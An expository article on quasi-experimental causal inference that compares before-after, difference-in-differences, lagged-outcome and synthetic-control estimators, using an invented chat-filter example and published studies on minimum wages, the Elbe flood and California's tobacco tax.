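# Choosing among or averaging quasi-experimental estimators when a randomised trial is impossible

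## What a quasi-experiment estimates, and when a trial is impossible

A quasi-experiment estimates the effect of an intervention, such as a law, a tax or a medical service, that was not assigned at random. Researchers compare people who received the intervention with people who did not, with the same people at an earlier date, or with both. Economists and epidemiologists depend on such studies because governments seldom assign policies by lottery. Analysts can usually apply several methods to the same data, and the resulting estimates can differ in size or even in sign. Without a trial to check the estimates against, the analyst has to pick one, combine them or report their spread.

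### The missing counterfactual

Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) introduces potential outcomes with the example of a person who has a headache and may or may not take an aspirin. The notation goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923. Y(1) is how the person feels an hour later with the pill, and Y(0) is how the same person feels at the same hour without it. The effect of the aspirin is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes happens, so nobody can compute the difference. The outcome that did not happen is called the counterfactual. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) likens this to a missing-data problem, which is difficult because half of the potential outcomes are always missing.

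If a person had a headache before taking a pill and none after it, we still have only one potential outcome for each unit. As Ding points out, the person before and the person after count as two different units, with four potential outcomes between them, and we see two of the four. The headache might have gone away by itself. Comparing before and after gives the pill's effect only if the headache would have stayed as it was without the pill, and no observation can confirm that.

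Individual effects are therefore out of reach, but averages may not be. The quantity that evaluators of a policy usually want is the average effect on the treated: the mean difference, among units that got the intervention, between what happened and what would have happened without it. With Z = 1 for treated units, Z = 0 for untreated ones and E for an average,

average effect on the treated = E[Y(1) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 1].

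Anyone with the data can compute the left-hand average, which is simply how the treated group fared. The other average is the group's counterfactual. Suppose an analyst fills the gap with the outcomes of untreated people. The difference between the two groups then equals

average effect on the treated + { E[Y(0) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0] }.

The term in braces is selection bias, the gap that would have separated the groups even if nobody had been treated.

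Selection bias can be large. Ding simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment changes the outcome by about −0.5 on average, where higher outcomes are better. A "perfect doctor", who knows every patient's individual effect, treats only the patients who will not be harmed. The treated then score 2.17 higher than the untreated. A "clueless doctor", who tosses a coin for each patient, gets a difference of −0.55, close to the true average. The perfect doctor's treated patients gain only about 0.64 on average, as calculated from the distributions in the simulation. Most of the 2.17 arises because the people who gain from this treatment would have done well anyway.

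### What the coin toss does

Random assignment makes selection bias zero in expectation, which is a weaker guarantee than many accounts suggest. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, Deaton and Cartwright express a trial's result as the average effect on the treated plus the net imbalance in all other causes of the outcome. The imbalance averages to zero over infinitely many hypothetical repetitions of the trial, but it can be any size in a single trial. They criticise a World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank manual for telling readers that a trial's estimate is the programme's true impact.

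Still, this error is benign. *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* quotes the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, who notes that randomisation lets researchers make severe confounding (a serious imbalance in other causes) as improbable as they like by enlarging the groups. The trial's standard error also describes how big the imbalance is likely to be.

A quasi-experiment does not assign treatment at random, so researchers need an assumption to estimate the average outcome the treated group would have had without treatment. They might assume that the group's average would have stayed the same, that it would have matched that of a comparison group (untreated units not formed by randomisation), or that the two groups' averages would have changed by the same amount. People and places mostly choose their policies, or have them chosen for a reason, which is why *Natural Experiments*,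 a review of methods in public health, treats selective exposure as a key difficulty of such studies.

### When there can be no trial

Some interventions, such as the national levies on sugary drinks in Barbados and the United Kingdom, reach everyone at once and leave no untreated citizens to form a control arm. *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* (de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2021) allows for cases where the treated group is the whole population and the analyst has to construct its counterfactual.

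In other cases, untreated places exist but only one place adopts the policy. Scotland introduced a minimum price per unit of alcohol in 2018, and randomising a single country is meaningless. Evaluators instead compared Scottish trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions with trends in England, which had no such law (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*).

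Ethics can forbid a trial, though when it does is a matter of judgement. Deaton and Cartwright recount the case of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing. In its inventors' early work, mortality fell from 80 to 20 percent. The investigators still felt bound to run a trial, and used a rule that made babies more likely to be assigned to whichever treatment was doing better. One baby received conventional care and died; eleven received ECMO and lived. In a standard trial that followed, four of ten babies in the control group died, as did none of the nine on ECMO. A trial was therefore feasible, and the objection to it is ethical. There is less room for argument about harmful exposures. Researchers could not have assigned pregnant women to famine, but they have learned much about its prenatal effects from the Dutch Hunger Winter, when the German occupiers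 cut off food to the west of the Netherlands.

Effects can also spill over to untreated people. If my friends get flu shots, my risk of flu falls. A trial that vaccinated half of a school and compared the two halves would understate the vaccine's effect, because the unvaccinated half would also catch less flu. Randomising whole towns helps if infection rarely passes between them and there are enough towns.

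Some outcomes are also too rare to study in a trial. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima span more than thirty years of nuclear power worldwide, so no trial of a reactor safety rule could run long enough to observe sufficient meltdowns in each arm. Even rare events that affect individuals require a great deal of follow-up. At an annual risk of 1 in 100,000, a control group needs two million person-years to produce an expected twenty events.

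A trial is sometimes called impossible only because nobody proposed randomisation early enough. Craig and colleagues note that researchers can occasionally negotiate it with policy makers at the planning stage, and that some policies already include it, as when a city allocates housing places by lottery. When a trial really is impossible, the reason tends to weaken quasi-experiments too. A universal policy leaves neither a control arm for a trial nor a comparison group for a quasi-experiment. With a single adopter, the effect of the law is confounded with anything else that happened to Scotland in 2018. Spillovers contaminate comparison groups whether or not they were formed by randomisation.

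### Estimand, estimator, assumption

The *estimand* is the quantity we want to know, here the effect of minimum pricing on deaths in Scotland. The *estimator* is a rule that turns data into a number, for instance the Scottish change in deaths minus the English change. The *identifying assumption* is the claim about the counterfactual that justifies treating that number as an estimate of the effect. Here, the assumption is that deaths in the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the law.

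*Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) notes that any function of the sample is an estimator, even a rule that reports the first observation and ignores the rest, and that authors often confuse estimation with identification. An effect is identified if one could work it out from the exact population distribution of the observable data, with no sampling noise. *Credible causal inference beyond toy models* (2024) gives a method for finding the assumption that a given estimator needs, which is to write the estimator's average value in terms of potential outcomes and subtract the estimand. The difference is the bias, and the identifying assumption is whatever makes it zero. The selection-bias formula above applies this method to a simple comparison of two groups.

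Two estimates can also disagree because they have different estimands, and both may be correct. For example, the effect minimum pricing had in Scotland is a different quantity from the effect it would have in England. In Ding's simulation, the average effect is negative over all patients but positive over the perfect doctor's patients. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) uses the term "estimand misspecification" for targeting the wrong estimand, a mistake worth ruling out before choosing between methods.

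### A dispute over the label

Calling a study quasi-experimental tends to raise readers' trust in it. Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, object that the literature uses the word in two senses. In the strict sense, the effect is identified under assumptions that hardly anyone would contest, as when a lottery decides who gets a benefit. In the loose sense, the method can adjust for unobserved differences between groups, but only under assumptions that may be highly contestable. They think only designs that meet the strict definition deserve the extra trust.

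Their test case is difference-in-differences, the estimator in the Scottish example, which subtracts the comparison group's change from the treated group's change. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed equally on average without treatment. This assumption does not concern how units came to be treated. If treatment were as good as random, comparing the groups' outcomes afterwards would be enough. The assumption also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the risk of an outcome rises from 0.05 to 0.10 in the untreated group and, without treatment, would have risen from 0.35 to 0.40 in the treated group. The trends are parallel because both risks rise by 0.05. But the untreated risk has doubled, so an analyst who assumed equal ratios instead of equal differences would put the treated group's counterfactual risk at 0.70. Logic alone rarely gives a reason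 to prefer differences to ratios, or the reverse.

Many researchers use "quasi-experiment" more broadly. Wing and colleagues (2018), in the *Annual Review of Public Health*, call difference-in-differences a quasi-experimental design. Craig and colleagues prefer a broad definition of the near-synonym "natural experiment", arguing that design labels are a poor guide to quality and that "as-if randomised" is hard to pin down. Researchers disagree about whether the term fits even the founding example, John Snow's study of cholera in Victorian London. De Vocht and colleagues report that the rival water companies served houses in an essentially random pattern. Renson and Westreich doubt this, citing death rates of 14 and 8 per 1,000 in the two groups before the change in water source.

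On the substance, Renson and Westreich seem right that the name of a design does not make an untestable assumption more credible. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) classifies how papers defend their methods, and has a separate category for those that only cite earlier studies with a similar design. Kahn-Lang and Lang (2018), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*, argue that authors should go further and explain why the two groups started at different levels, and why the cause of that difference would not also have affected their trends.

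### Two kinds of error

An estimate can be wrong because the sample is unrepresentative by chance. This sampling error shrinks as data accumulate. Design bias, the error that comes from a false identifying assumption, remains however much data is collected. If English deaths would have risen faster than Scottish ones even without the law, a study of ten million people would be as biased as a study of ten thousand.

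Mean squared error puts both on one scale. It is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, and it splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

An estimate's error is the difference between the estimate and its long-run average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged, the cross-term is zero because the estimate's deviations from its own average cancel. The mean squared error is therefore the variance plus the squared bias.

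Suppose a law prevents 10 deaths per 100,000 people. Estimator A is right on average, with a standard error (the square root of its variance) of 6. Estimator B gives 13 on average, a bias of 3, with a standard error of 2. Quadrupling the number of independent observations halves a standard error.

| Amount of data | Mean squared error of A | Mean squared error of B |
|---|---|---|
| Present sample | 0² + 6² = 36 | 3² + 2² = 13 |
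| Four times as much | 0² + 3² = 9 | 3² + 1² = 10 |
| A hundred times as much | 0² + 0.6² = 0.36 | 3² + 0.2² = 9.04 |

The biased estimator is much better in the present sample. Deaton and Cartwright make the same point about trials, where they say it will often be sensible to accept some bias for greater precision. With enough data, the ranking reverses, and B's 95 percent confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. In the bottom row, the interval would typically run from about 12.6 to 13.4, which excludes the true value of 10.

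The table also assumes that the biases of A and B are known, which is never true for an analyst of a quasi-experiment. The data give a standard error for each estimator, but calculating the biases requires the counterfactual, so the analyst cannot calculate which estimator has the smaller mean squared error.

### Select, average, or neither

If an analyst has three estimates of the same average effect on the treated, each resting on a different assumption, and all three would still differ with unlimited data, then at most one of the assumptions is true, and possibly none is. Selecting one estimate means relying on its assumption. Averaging includes at least two biased estimates, but their biases may have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the average can be closer to the truth than a badly chosen single estimate. Reporting the whole spread avoids having to choose, but the range may be too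 wide to act on and may still exclude the true effect. Craig and colleagues sensibly advise evaluators to combine methods with different weaknesses, but doing so is also how analysts end up with conflicting estimates. Whether selecting or averaging is justified depends on what can be learned about the biases from outside the estimates.

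## Four estimates from one table of averages

This example uses invented figures. Two companies run chat services, and each counts harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations in two successive quarters. One company adds a filter between the quarters.

| Service | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a filter | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| No filter | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| Gap between the services | 20 | 6 | −14 |

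The filter's effect on the service that adopted it is 30 − N, where N is the rate that service would have had in the second quarter without the filter. We cannot observe N, and four common estimators substitute four different numbers for it.

| Estimator | Value used for N | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before-after | 50 | 30 − 50 = −20 |
| Post-only comparison | 24 | 30 − 24 = +6 |
| Difference-in-differences | 50 − 6 = 44 | 30 − 44 = −14 |
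| Lagged-outcome adjustment | 24 + 0.6 × 20 = 36 | 30 − 36 = −6 |

The four estimates are that the filter prevented 20, 14 or 6 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations, or that it caused 6. The arithmetic is correct in all four, and counting more conversations would not reconcile them.

The bias of each estimate is the true N minus the value the analyst used for N. If the analyst uses 44 and the true N is 36, the estimate is −14 and the true effect is −6, so the bias is −8.

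### The assumption behind each number

The before-after estimator compares the service's rate with its own earlier rate. It is right if the average would have stayed at 50 without the filter. Otherwise its bias is N − 50, the change that would have happened anyway. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*, an evaluation of a course for doctoral students, explicitly assumes that each participant's second score would have equalled the first without the course. Estimating an average effect requires a slightly weaker assumption, because individual scores can change as long as the changes cancel out. *Natural Experiments* gives the example of a study of suicide in Sri Lanka before and after bans on importing pesticides, whose estimate is right only if nothing else changed the suicide rate.

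This is hard to believe for malaria, because cases rise and fall with the climate. A spraying campaign that happened to precede a dry year would look effective even if it had no effect. *Methodological Considerations for Use of Routine Health Information System Data* recommends also measuring the change in suitable areas without the programme, where they exist. In the filter example, −20 would be right if the filtered service had kept the same users and underlying model, while the other service's rate fell for a reason specific to that service, such as closing the accounts of a few abusive customers.

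The post-only comparison ignores the first quarter. It assumes that the two services would have had equal rates in the second quarter without the filter, and its bias is N − 24, the gap that would have remained between them. Even without random assignment, its estimate of +6 could be right if the first-quarter gap had a temporary cause, such as a trick for evading safeguards that circulated among one service's users for a few weeks and then stopped working. But +6 would mean that the filter increased harmful outputs, which is possible but odd, and therefore a reason to doubt the assumption.

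Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call difference-in-differences arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design. Under parallel trends, the filtered service would have improved by 6, as the other one did, which puts N at 44. If parallel trends is false, the bias is

(N − 50) − (24 − 30) = N − 44,

the filtered service's untreated change minus the other service's change. The estimate would be right if the filtered service had always attracted users with riskier requests, who add 20 to its rate in every quarter, and if both services ran on the same model and an update to it removed 6 from each. Parallel trends allows the groups to differ in unobserved ways, but only in ways that have "a constant additive effect on the mean outcome", as *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) puts it.

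Renson and Westreich list two further assumptions that no data can verify. Causal consistency means that the outcome we observe for a treated unit is its potential outcome under that treatment. No anticipation means that the treatment did not affect outcomes before it began. The second assumption would fail if abusive users began leaving when the company announced its filter. If the first-quarter rate would otherwise have been 55, then under parallel trends N would be 49 and the effect −19, so the usual calculation would understate the effect by about a quarter.

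Lagged-outcome adjustment needs more data than the table contains. Suppose each service's rate is an average over many customer accounts. The analyst fits a straight line to the accounts at the unfiltered service, predicting each account's second-quarter rate from its first-quarter rate. The slope is 0.6, so an account with 10 more harmful outputs than another in the first quarter had, on average, 6 more in the second. A least-squares line passes through the point of averages, which here is 30 in the first quarter and 24 in the second. For accounts that averaged 50 in the first quarter, the line therefore predicts a second-quarter average of 24 + 0.6 × 20 = 36.

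This prediction is good if the straight line fits and ignorability given past outcomes holds. Ignorability here means that, without the filter, accounts with the same first-quarter rate would have fared alike in the second quarter at either service. If the line fits, the bias, N − 36, is the average second-quarter difference that would have remained, even without the filter, between the filtered and unfiltered accounts with the same first-quarter rate. The bias would be zero if a company had assigned accounts to the filter with a probability that depended only on their first-quarter rates.

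### How much of the gap would have lasted

Three of the four estimators are versions of one formula:

estimated effect = after-period gap − b × before-period gap.

With the invented figures, this is 6 − 20b. Setting b = 0 gives the post-only comparison, b = 1 gives difference-in-differences, and the estimated slope, b = 0.6, gives lagged-outcome adjustment. The before-after estimator is not in this family because it does not use the comparison group. Matching its estimate of −20 would require b = 1.3.

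Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, show that the formula is purely numerical, so it holds for any data, whatever assumption is true. They consider estimating b by fitting the line to the comparison group only, as above, or by fitting it to everyone with an extra term for being in the treated group. The two methods usually give different slopes and therefore different effect estimates.

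Now let p be the share of the initial gap that would have persisted without the filter. The second-quarter gap would then have been 20p, so N = 24 + 20p and the true effect is 6 − 20p. Subtracting the truth from the estimate gives

bias = (6 − 20b) − (6 − 20p) = 20(p − b).

Choosing b therefore means guessing p. The post-only comparison is right if none of the gap would have lasted, and difference-in-differences is right if all of it would have. p can exceed 1 if the services would have drifted further apart, or fall below 0 if they would have changed places. With an initial gap of 20, an error of 0.1 in b moves the estimate by 2, and the estimate changes sign at b = 0.3.

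Lagged-outcome adjustment still requires the guess, even though b is estimated from the data. The slope b measures how far differences between accounts at one service persisted, but the bias depends on p, how far the difference between the two services would have persisted. If there are many accounts, the slope will have a small standard error, but that precision does not reduce the uncertainty about p.

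### Regression to the mean

Ordinary data should produce a slope below 1. An account's rate in any quarter depends partly on lasting factors, such as what the customer uses the service for, and partly on luck. The accounts with the highest rates tend to have both lasting factors that raise the rate and bad luck, and the luck does not carry over. Extreme measurements therefore tend to be followed by less extreme ones, a pattern called *regression to the mean*. If lasting differences make up 60 percent of the variance between accounts and luck makes up the rest, the slope is 0.6.

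Ding and Li's data on road crashes in Pennsylvania include 1,655 stretches of road that never received rumble strips (grooves that alert drowsy drivers). Of these, 53 had three or more crashes in 2008 but averaged 0.66 four years later. The 1,102 stretches with no crashes in 2008 averaged 0.37 four years later. Crashes on the 53 worst stretches therefore fell by more than two per stretch without rumble strips. If engineers had installed strips there, a before-after study would have wrongly attributed that fall to them.

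A reply to Andrew Gelman's blog post *Difference-in-difference estimators are a special case of lagged regression* (2007) cites Paul Allison's rule for choosing between the two methods. Lagged regression suits data in which a gap between two groups shrinks as much as a gap between two members of the same group. If individuals drift back towards their own group's average while the groups stay as far apart as before, difference-in-differences is more suitable.

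Two histories of the filter illustrate the rule. In the first, the companies have different kinds of customers. Luck largely averages out over thousands of accounts, so nearly all of the gap of 20 is lasting. A model update removes 6 from each service, so N is 44 and the filter's effect is −14. Lagged-outcome adjustment gives −6 because it is based on the assumption that the gap would have shrunk by 40 percent.

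In the second history, a single company has a pool of accounts that average 40. It assigns half of them to the filter, with a probability that depends only on the first-quarter rate and rises with it. The chosen half averages 50, partly through bad luck, and the other half averages 30, partly through good luck. With no other change, a slope of 0.6 would bring the halves to 46 and 34. A model update removes 10 from every account, which leaves 36 and 24. N is now 36 and the effect is −6, but the difference-in-differences estimate wrongly includes a further reduction of 8 that came from the end of the bad luck.

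Both histories produce the same four averages and the same slope. An analyst could tell them apart only by finding out how accounts came to have the filter.

Some analysts try to make difference-in-differences more credible by matching treated units with untreated units that had similar outcomes beforehand. In the example, they would pick unfiltered accounts that averaged 50 in the first quarter. Those accounts come from a service that averages 30, so the fitted line puts them at 36 in the second quarter. Because the matched groups start with the same average, the estimate is the second-quarter difference, 30 − 36 = −6. This is lagged-outcome adjustment and relies on that method's assumption, even though the analyst still calls it difference-in-differences.

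*Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (2022) proves that if parallel trends already hold, matching on the earlier outcome introduces bias. *Constructing a More Closely Matched Control Group in a Difference-in-Differences Analysis* (2020) advises against such matching for the same reason. Ding and Li cite simulations by O'Neill and colleagues in which parallel trends failed and regression on the lagged outcome had less bias than matching or synthetic control (a weighted mix of untreated units). These findings are compatible because each depends on how the untreated outcomes behave. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* reports that matching on past outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others. The reviews that *Matching ≤ Hybrid ≤ Difference in Differences* (2024) surveys leave the general question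 open.

### The same number or the same percentage

Whether trends are parallel depends on the scale of measurement, so the filter example has a fifth possible estimate. The unfiltered service's fall of 6 was a fall of 20 percent. If the filtered service would also have improved by 20 percent without the filter, N is 40 and the effect is −10, the same result as setting b to 0.8.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, ask when an analyst can ignore the choice of scale. They consider changes of scale applied to each person's outcome, such as replacing wages with their logarithms. Parallel trends survives every such change that preserves the order of outcomes only if the whole distribution of untreated outcomes, and not merely its average, shifts in the same way in both groups. They find that this can happen in essentially three ways:

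- Treatment is as good as random, so the groups have the same distribution.
- Neither group's distribution would have changed over time.
- Each group is a mixture, in the same proportions, of people for whom treatment is as good as random and people whose outcomes would have stayed stable.

A post-only comparison is enough if treatment is as good as random, and a before-after comparison is enough if the distributions are stable, so the analyst needs both differences only in the third case, the mixture. Few real policies are likely to resemble the paper's illustration of this case. Half of each group is young workers, whose untreated earnings change over time but have the same distribution in both groups. The other half is older workers, whose untreated earnings differ between the groups but do not change. In both groups, average untreated earnings then rise by 10.47 and average log earnings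 rise by 0.50.

The condition also has a testable consequence. If it holds, applying difference-in-differences to each wage band separately gives the number of people who would have earned that wage without the policy. Roth and Sant'Anna do this for American states that raised their minimum wages. For 2007 to 2015, the calculation implies a negative number of workers at about $5 to $7 an hour, which is impossible, and a formal test rejects the condition (p < 0.001). For 2010 to 2015, the test does not reject it (p = 0.29). Roth and Sant'Anna caution that passing the test does not prove that the scale is harmless.

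Ignorability given past outcomes does not have this problem, as Ding and Li note. If two sets of accounts with the same past outcomes would have had the same distribution of rates, they would also have had the same distribution of log rates. But the straight line that analysts usually fit does depend on the scale, because a line that fits the rates will generally not fit their logarithms.

### Minimum wages in New Jersey and floods on the Elbe

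Ding and Li apply the two estimators to two published studies and treat the results as bounds on the effect under certain conditions. Card and Krueger studied fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in 1992, and in neighbouring Pennsylvania. The outcome is full-time-equivalent employees per restaurant. Bechtel and Hainmueller studied whether disaster relief after the 2002 Elbe flood in Germany won votes for the Social Democrats. The outcome is the party's percentage of the vote in each electoral district, and the 1998 election is the before period.

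| Estimator | b, New Jersey | Effect on employees | b, Elbe flood | Effect on vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 1 | 2.446 | 1 | 7.144 |
| Lagged outcome, line fitted to comparison group | 0.288 | 0.302 | 1.002 | 7.160 |
| Lagged outcome, line fitted to both groups | 0.475 | 0.865 | 0.997 | 7.121 |

Before the wage rise, New Jersey restaurants averaged 17.289 employees and Pennsylvania restaurants 20.299, a gap of −3.010. Difference-in-differences subtracts the whole gap, while the first version of lagged-outcome adjustment subtracts only 0.288 of it, so the estimates differ by (1 − 0.288) × 3.010, or about 2.14 employees. Relative to a starting average of about 17, difference-in-differences gives a rise of 14 percent and lagged-outcome adjustment a rise of less than 2 percent. Ding and Li report that the differences are statistically significant at the 5 percent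 level. Fitting a curve instead of a line barely changes the lower estimate, to 0.275 employees.

These figures imply a gap of about −0.56 after the wage rise, which would be the post-only estimate. A negative estimate would fit the textbook prediction that minimum wages reduce employment. The estimates vary from a large gain to almost no change to a small loss, depending on how much of the initial difference between the states one expects to last.

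The slope of 0.288 shows that staffing at individual Pennsylvania restaurants changed a great deal between the surveys, or that the surveys measured it poorly. Neither explanation implies that the difference between the two states would have shrunk to 29 percent of its original size. If that difference reflected something lasting about the restaurant trade in each state, the larger estimate is better. If New Jersey was in a temporary slump during the first survey, some of the recovery would have happened anyway.

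In Germany, a district's vote share in 1998 predicts its share in 2002 nearly one for one, so the slope is almost exactly 1. Multiplying the initial gap by 1.002 or 0.997 before subtracting it is practically the same as subtracting the whole gap. Ding and Li find that the groups' earlier vote shares differed considerably, so the estimates do not agree because the groups started out alike. The rounded figures imply an initial gap of roughly −8 percentage points, which would put the post-only estimate near zero. Agreement between the two estimators also does not rule out an error that affects both. If the party had been about to gain ground in the flooded districts for a reason unrelated to relief, both estimates would be too high by about the same amount.

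The Pennsylvania roads show the effect of a small initial gap. In 2008, 30 percent of the 331 stretches that would receive rumble strips had at least one crash, compared with 33 percent of the others. The value of b, calculated from the crash counts, is only about 0.13, but the gap it multiplies is only 3.5 percentage points. The estimated effect on the share of stretches with a crash is −2 points under parallel trends and −5 points under ignorability. The difference is large relative to the estimates themselves, though Ding and Li cannot distinguish the two results statistically.

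### Differencing only part of the way

Gelman has long argued that b = 1 is usually a poor choice. In a 2007 post, he described difference-in-differences as a lagged regression with its coefficient restricted to 1, and considered the unrestricted version better. People who replied objected that the two methods have different assumptions, and he allowed that each is probably suited to different situations. Ding and Li agree with the objection. Fixing the coefficient at 1 reproduces the difference-in-differences estimate, but neither method's identifying assumption is a special case of the other's.

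*Slamming the sham* (Gelman and Vákár, 2019) reanalyses 38 experiments from the 1980s on whether magnetic fields affect the flow of calcium from chick brain tissue. The original researchers repeated each experiment with the field switched off, as a sham, and subtracted the sham result from the real one. This removes any bias that the two share, but it doubles the variance when both are equally noisy. The sham results averaged 0.01 and varied no more than chance would produce, so subtracting them in effect discarded half the data to correct a bias for which there was no evidence.

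The choice to subtract affected the researchers' conclusions. After subtraction, fields at 15, 45, 75, 105 and 135 hertz appeared to have strong effects and the frequencies in between weaker ones, and the researchers speculated about the physics of this alternating pattern. Without subtraction, the effects at 30 and 60 hertz also appear strong, and the pattern disappears.

Gelman and Vákár propose subtracting a fraction. Suppose the average bias is zero, V is the variance of the true biases across experiments, and s is the standard error of one sham result. The best fraction is then

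V / (V + s²).

If the biases are large compared with the noise, the fraction is close to 1. In the chick experiments, the estimated standard deviation of the biases is 0.008 and the typical standard error is about 0.04, so the fraction is roughly 0.04 and the sham results hardly affect the estimates. In simulations, the full Bayesian version of this method had a lower average error than subtracting either all or none of the sham results. However, Gelman and Vákár drew the simulated data from the method's own model, which favours the method.

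This reason for setting b below 1 has nothing to do with a gap that fades. In their model, the bias carries over completely from the sham to the real experiment, and full subtraction is unbiased. A fraction does better because the measurement of the bias is noisy. The same holds for the filter. Suppose the true first-quarter gap is g and would have lasted in full, and the analyst measures it with standard error s. If the errors in the two quarters are independent, subtracting b times the measured gap contributes

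(1 − b)²g² + b²s²

to the mean squared error, and the best b is g² / (g² + s²). For g = 2 and s = 2, that is one half, and subtracting half of the gap cuts this part of the error from 4 to 2. For g = 20 and s = 2, the best b is 0.99. To make 0.6 the best choice for a gap of 20, the standard error would have to be about 16. Measurement noise can justify ignoring small gaps, but it gives almost no reason to discount a large and well-measured one.

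Defenders of difference-in-differences reply that Gelman's regression is not consistent under parallel trends, meaning that it does not get arbitrarily close to the estimand as the sample grows. If the filter's true effect is −14 and parallel trends holds, difference-in-differences approaches −14 as the number of accounts rises, but regression with a slope of 0.6 stays at −6. There is a fair case against relying on consistency alone, since nobody has infinite data and researchers usually enlarge their samples by adding new places and years, which changes the effect they are estimating. But that does not make a bias of 8 acceptable in a study that already has plenty of accounts. The objection applies to a slope taken from individual accounts, which stays at 0.6, but not to the fraction V / (V + s²), which approaches 1 as the noise disappears, provided the true biases vary at all.

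The fraction has a different weakness because it requires knowing V. Gelman and Vákár could estimate V from 38 pairs of experiments, but an evaluator of one filter or one minimum wage has only a single pair of groups. In *Better Than Difference in Differences* (2023), Gelman acknowledges that the data from a single study cannot reveal the best adjustment, and he calls the extension to that case an open question. In *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (2026), he recommends partial adjustment in general and, for a one-off study, using prior information about the likely bias, though he says he has no good example of how to do it.

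## Estimators that use many time periods

A longer series of data shows how the treated group's outcome was moving before the intervention and whether the gap between the groups tended to last, which two periods cannot show. Several estimators use that history to choose the trend, the comparison group or the baseline years, whereas difference-in-differences fixes all three in advance. All these estimators still assume that some pattern from before the intervention would have continued without it.

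The standard test case is Proposition 99, which California's voters passed in November 1988. From January 1989 it raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking education, so any estimate measures the effect of the whole programme, not just the tax. The usual data set gives annual cigarette sales per head in 39 states from 1970 to 2000, covering 19 years before the programme and 12 years after it began. California's sales averaged about 116 packs a year in the first period and 60 in the second. The before-after estimate is therefore −56 packs, but it doesn't separate the programme's effect from the nationwide decline in smoking.

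### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series needs no comparison group. The analyst fits a trend to the treated unit's pre-intervention outcomes, projects it over the later years and subtracts the projection from the observed outcomes. The average difference is the estimated effect.

In *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R*, a tutorial with code, Mendez (2026) fits a straight line to California's data for 1970–1988. The line falls by 1.78 packs a year. Extended to 2000, it predicts an average of 88.6 packs for the years after the tax. The actual average was 60.4, so the estimated effect is −28.3 packs.

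In 1988, before the programme began, the line was already too high, at about 100 packs when Californians bought 90.1. By the late 1980s sales were falling faster than the line, so the estimate of the law's effect includes the continuation of that faster fall.

Mendez then uses software to choose the trend. ARIMA models forecast a series from its own recent values and changes, and the software picks one by a criterion that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. The chosen model forecasts how the annual change in sales will change. With its fitted coefficient of −0.63, the projected annual fall soon settles at a weighted average of the last two observed falls, with 62 percent of the weight on the latest. A twelve-year projection therefore depends almost entirely on sales in 1986, 1987 and 1988. Projected sales drop by roughly 5 packs a year and average 55.8, which is below what Californians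 actually bought, so the estimate is +4.55, which taken literally means that the anti-smoking programme increased smoking.

Hardly anyone would believe that, and the model gives little support for it. Even if the model is correct, its fitted error variance implies a standard error of about 17 packs for the twelve-year average, so the result is also compatible with a reduction of 25 packs. Still, two routine ways of extrapolating the same 19 numbers give estimates of −28 and +5 packs.

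A common variant, segmented regression, fits separate lines before and after the intervention and reports the jump and the change in slope. For California, the jump is −20.1 packs and the slope steepens by 1.49 packs a year. The jump is the effect in 1989 alone, while other methods estimate an average over twelve years. Mendez therefore compares different estimands in counting −20.1 as agreeing with those methods' results, which range from −13 to −20. The segmented fit's twelve-year average is −20.1 − 5.5 × 1.49, or −28.3 again, because its pre-intervention line is the same.

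### Synthetic control

The alternative to projecting California's own past sales is to compare it with states whose sales moved similarly. The estimate depends heavily on which states are chosen. Mendez uses only Nevada as the comparison group and only the years 1984 to 1993, and gets a difference-in-differences estimate of −5.7 packs with a standard error of 5.4. Nevada's sales fell by 21 packs over those years, compared with 27 in California.

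Synthetic control replaces the hand-picked neighbour with a weighted mix of untreated units. In 1988, sales were 90.1 packs in California, 134.4 in Nevada and 64.7 in Utah. A mix of 64 percent Utah and 36 percent Nevada matches California's figure. By 1995, the same mix had fallen to 76.1 packs and California to 64.4, which would make that year's effect −11.7 packs.

Matching a single year is too easy, because many other mixes would also do it. The full method therefore matches the whole earlier path. It chooses weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, to minimise

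Σ (California's sales in year t − Σ wᵢ × state i's sales in year t)²,

where the outer sum runs over the years before the intervention. The weights then stay fixed, and the later gap between California and its synthetic version is the estimated effect. Many versions also match other characteristics, such as income or cigarette prices. Mendez's version puts 34 percent of the weight on Utah, 24 on Nevada, 18 on Montana, 18 on Colorado and 6 on Connecticut, and practically none on the other 33 states.

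Weights of this kind can only interpolate, so if California had had the highest sales in the country every year, no mix of other states could have matched it. The Tax Policy Center's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool* lists two conditions for the method: the treated region must lie within the range of the others, and the outcome must have a roughly linear relation to the matching variables. The policy must also not affect the untreated regions. The data measure sales, so if smokers crossed into Nevada to avoid the tax, Nevada's sales would rise. With a quarter of the weight on Nevada, every 4 extra packs per head sold there would exaggerate the programme's effect by about 1 pack per head.

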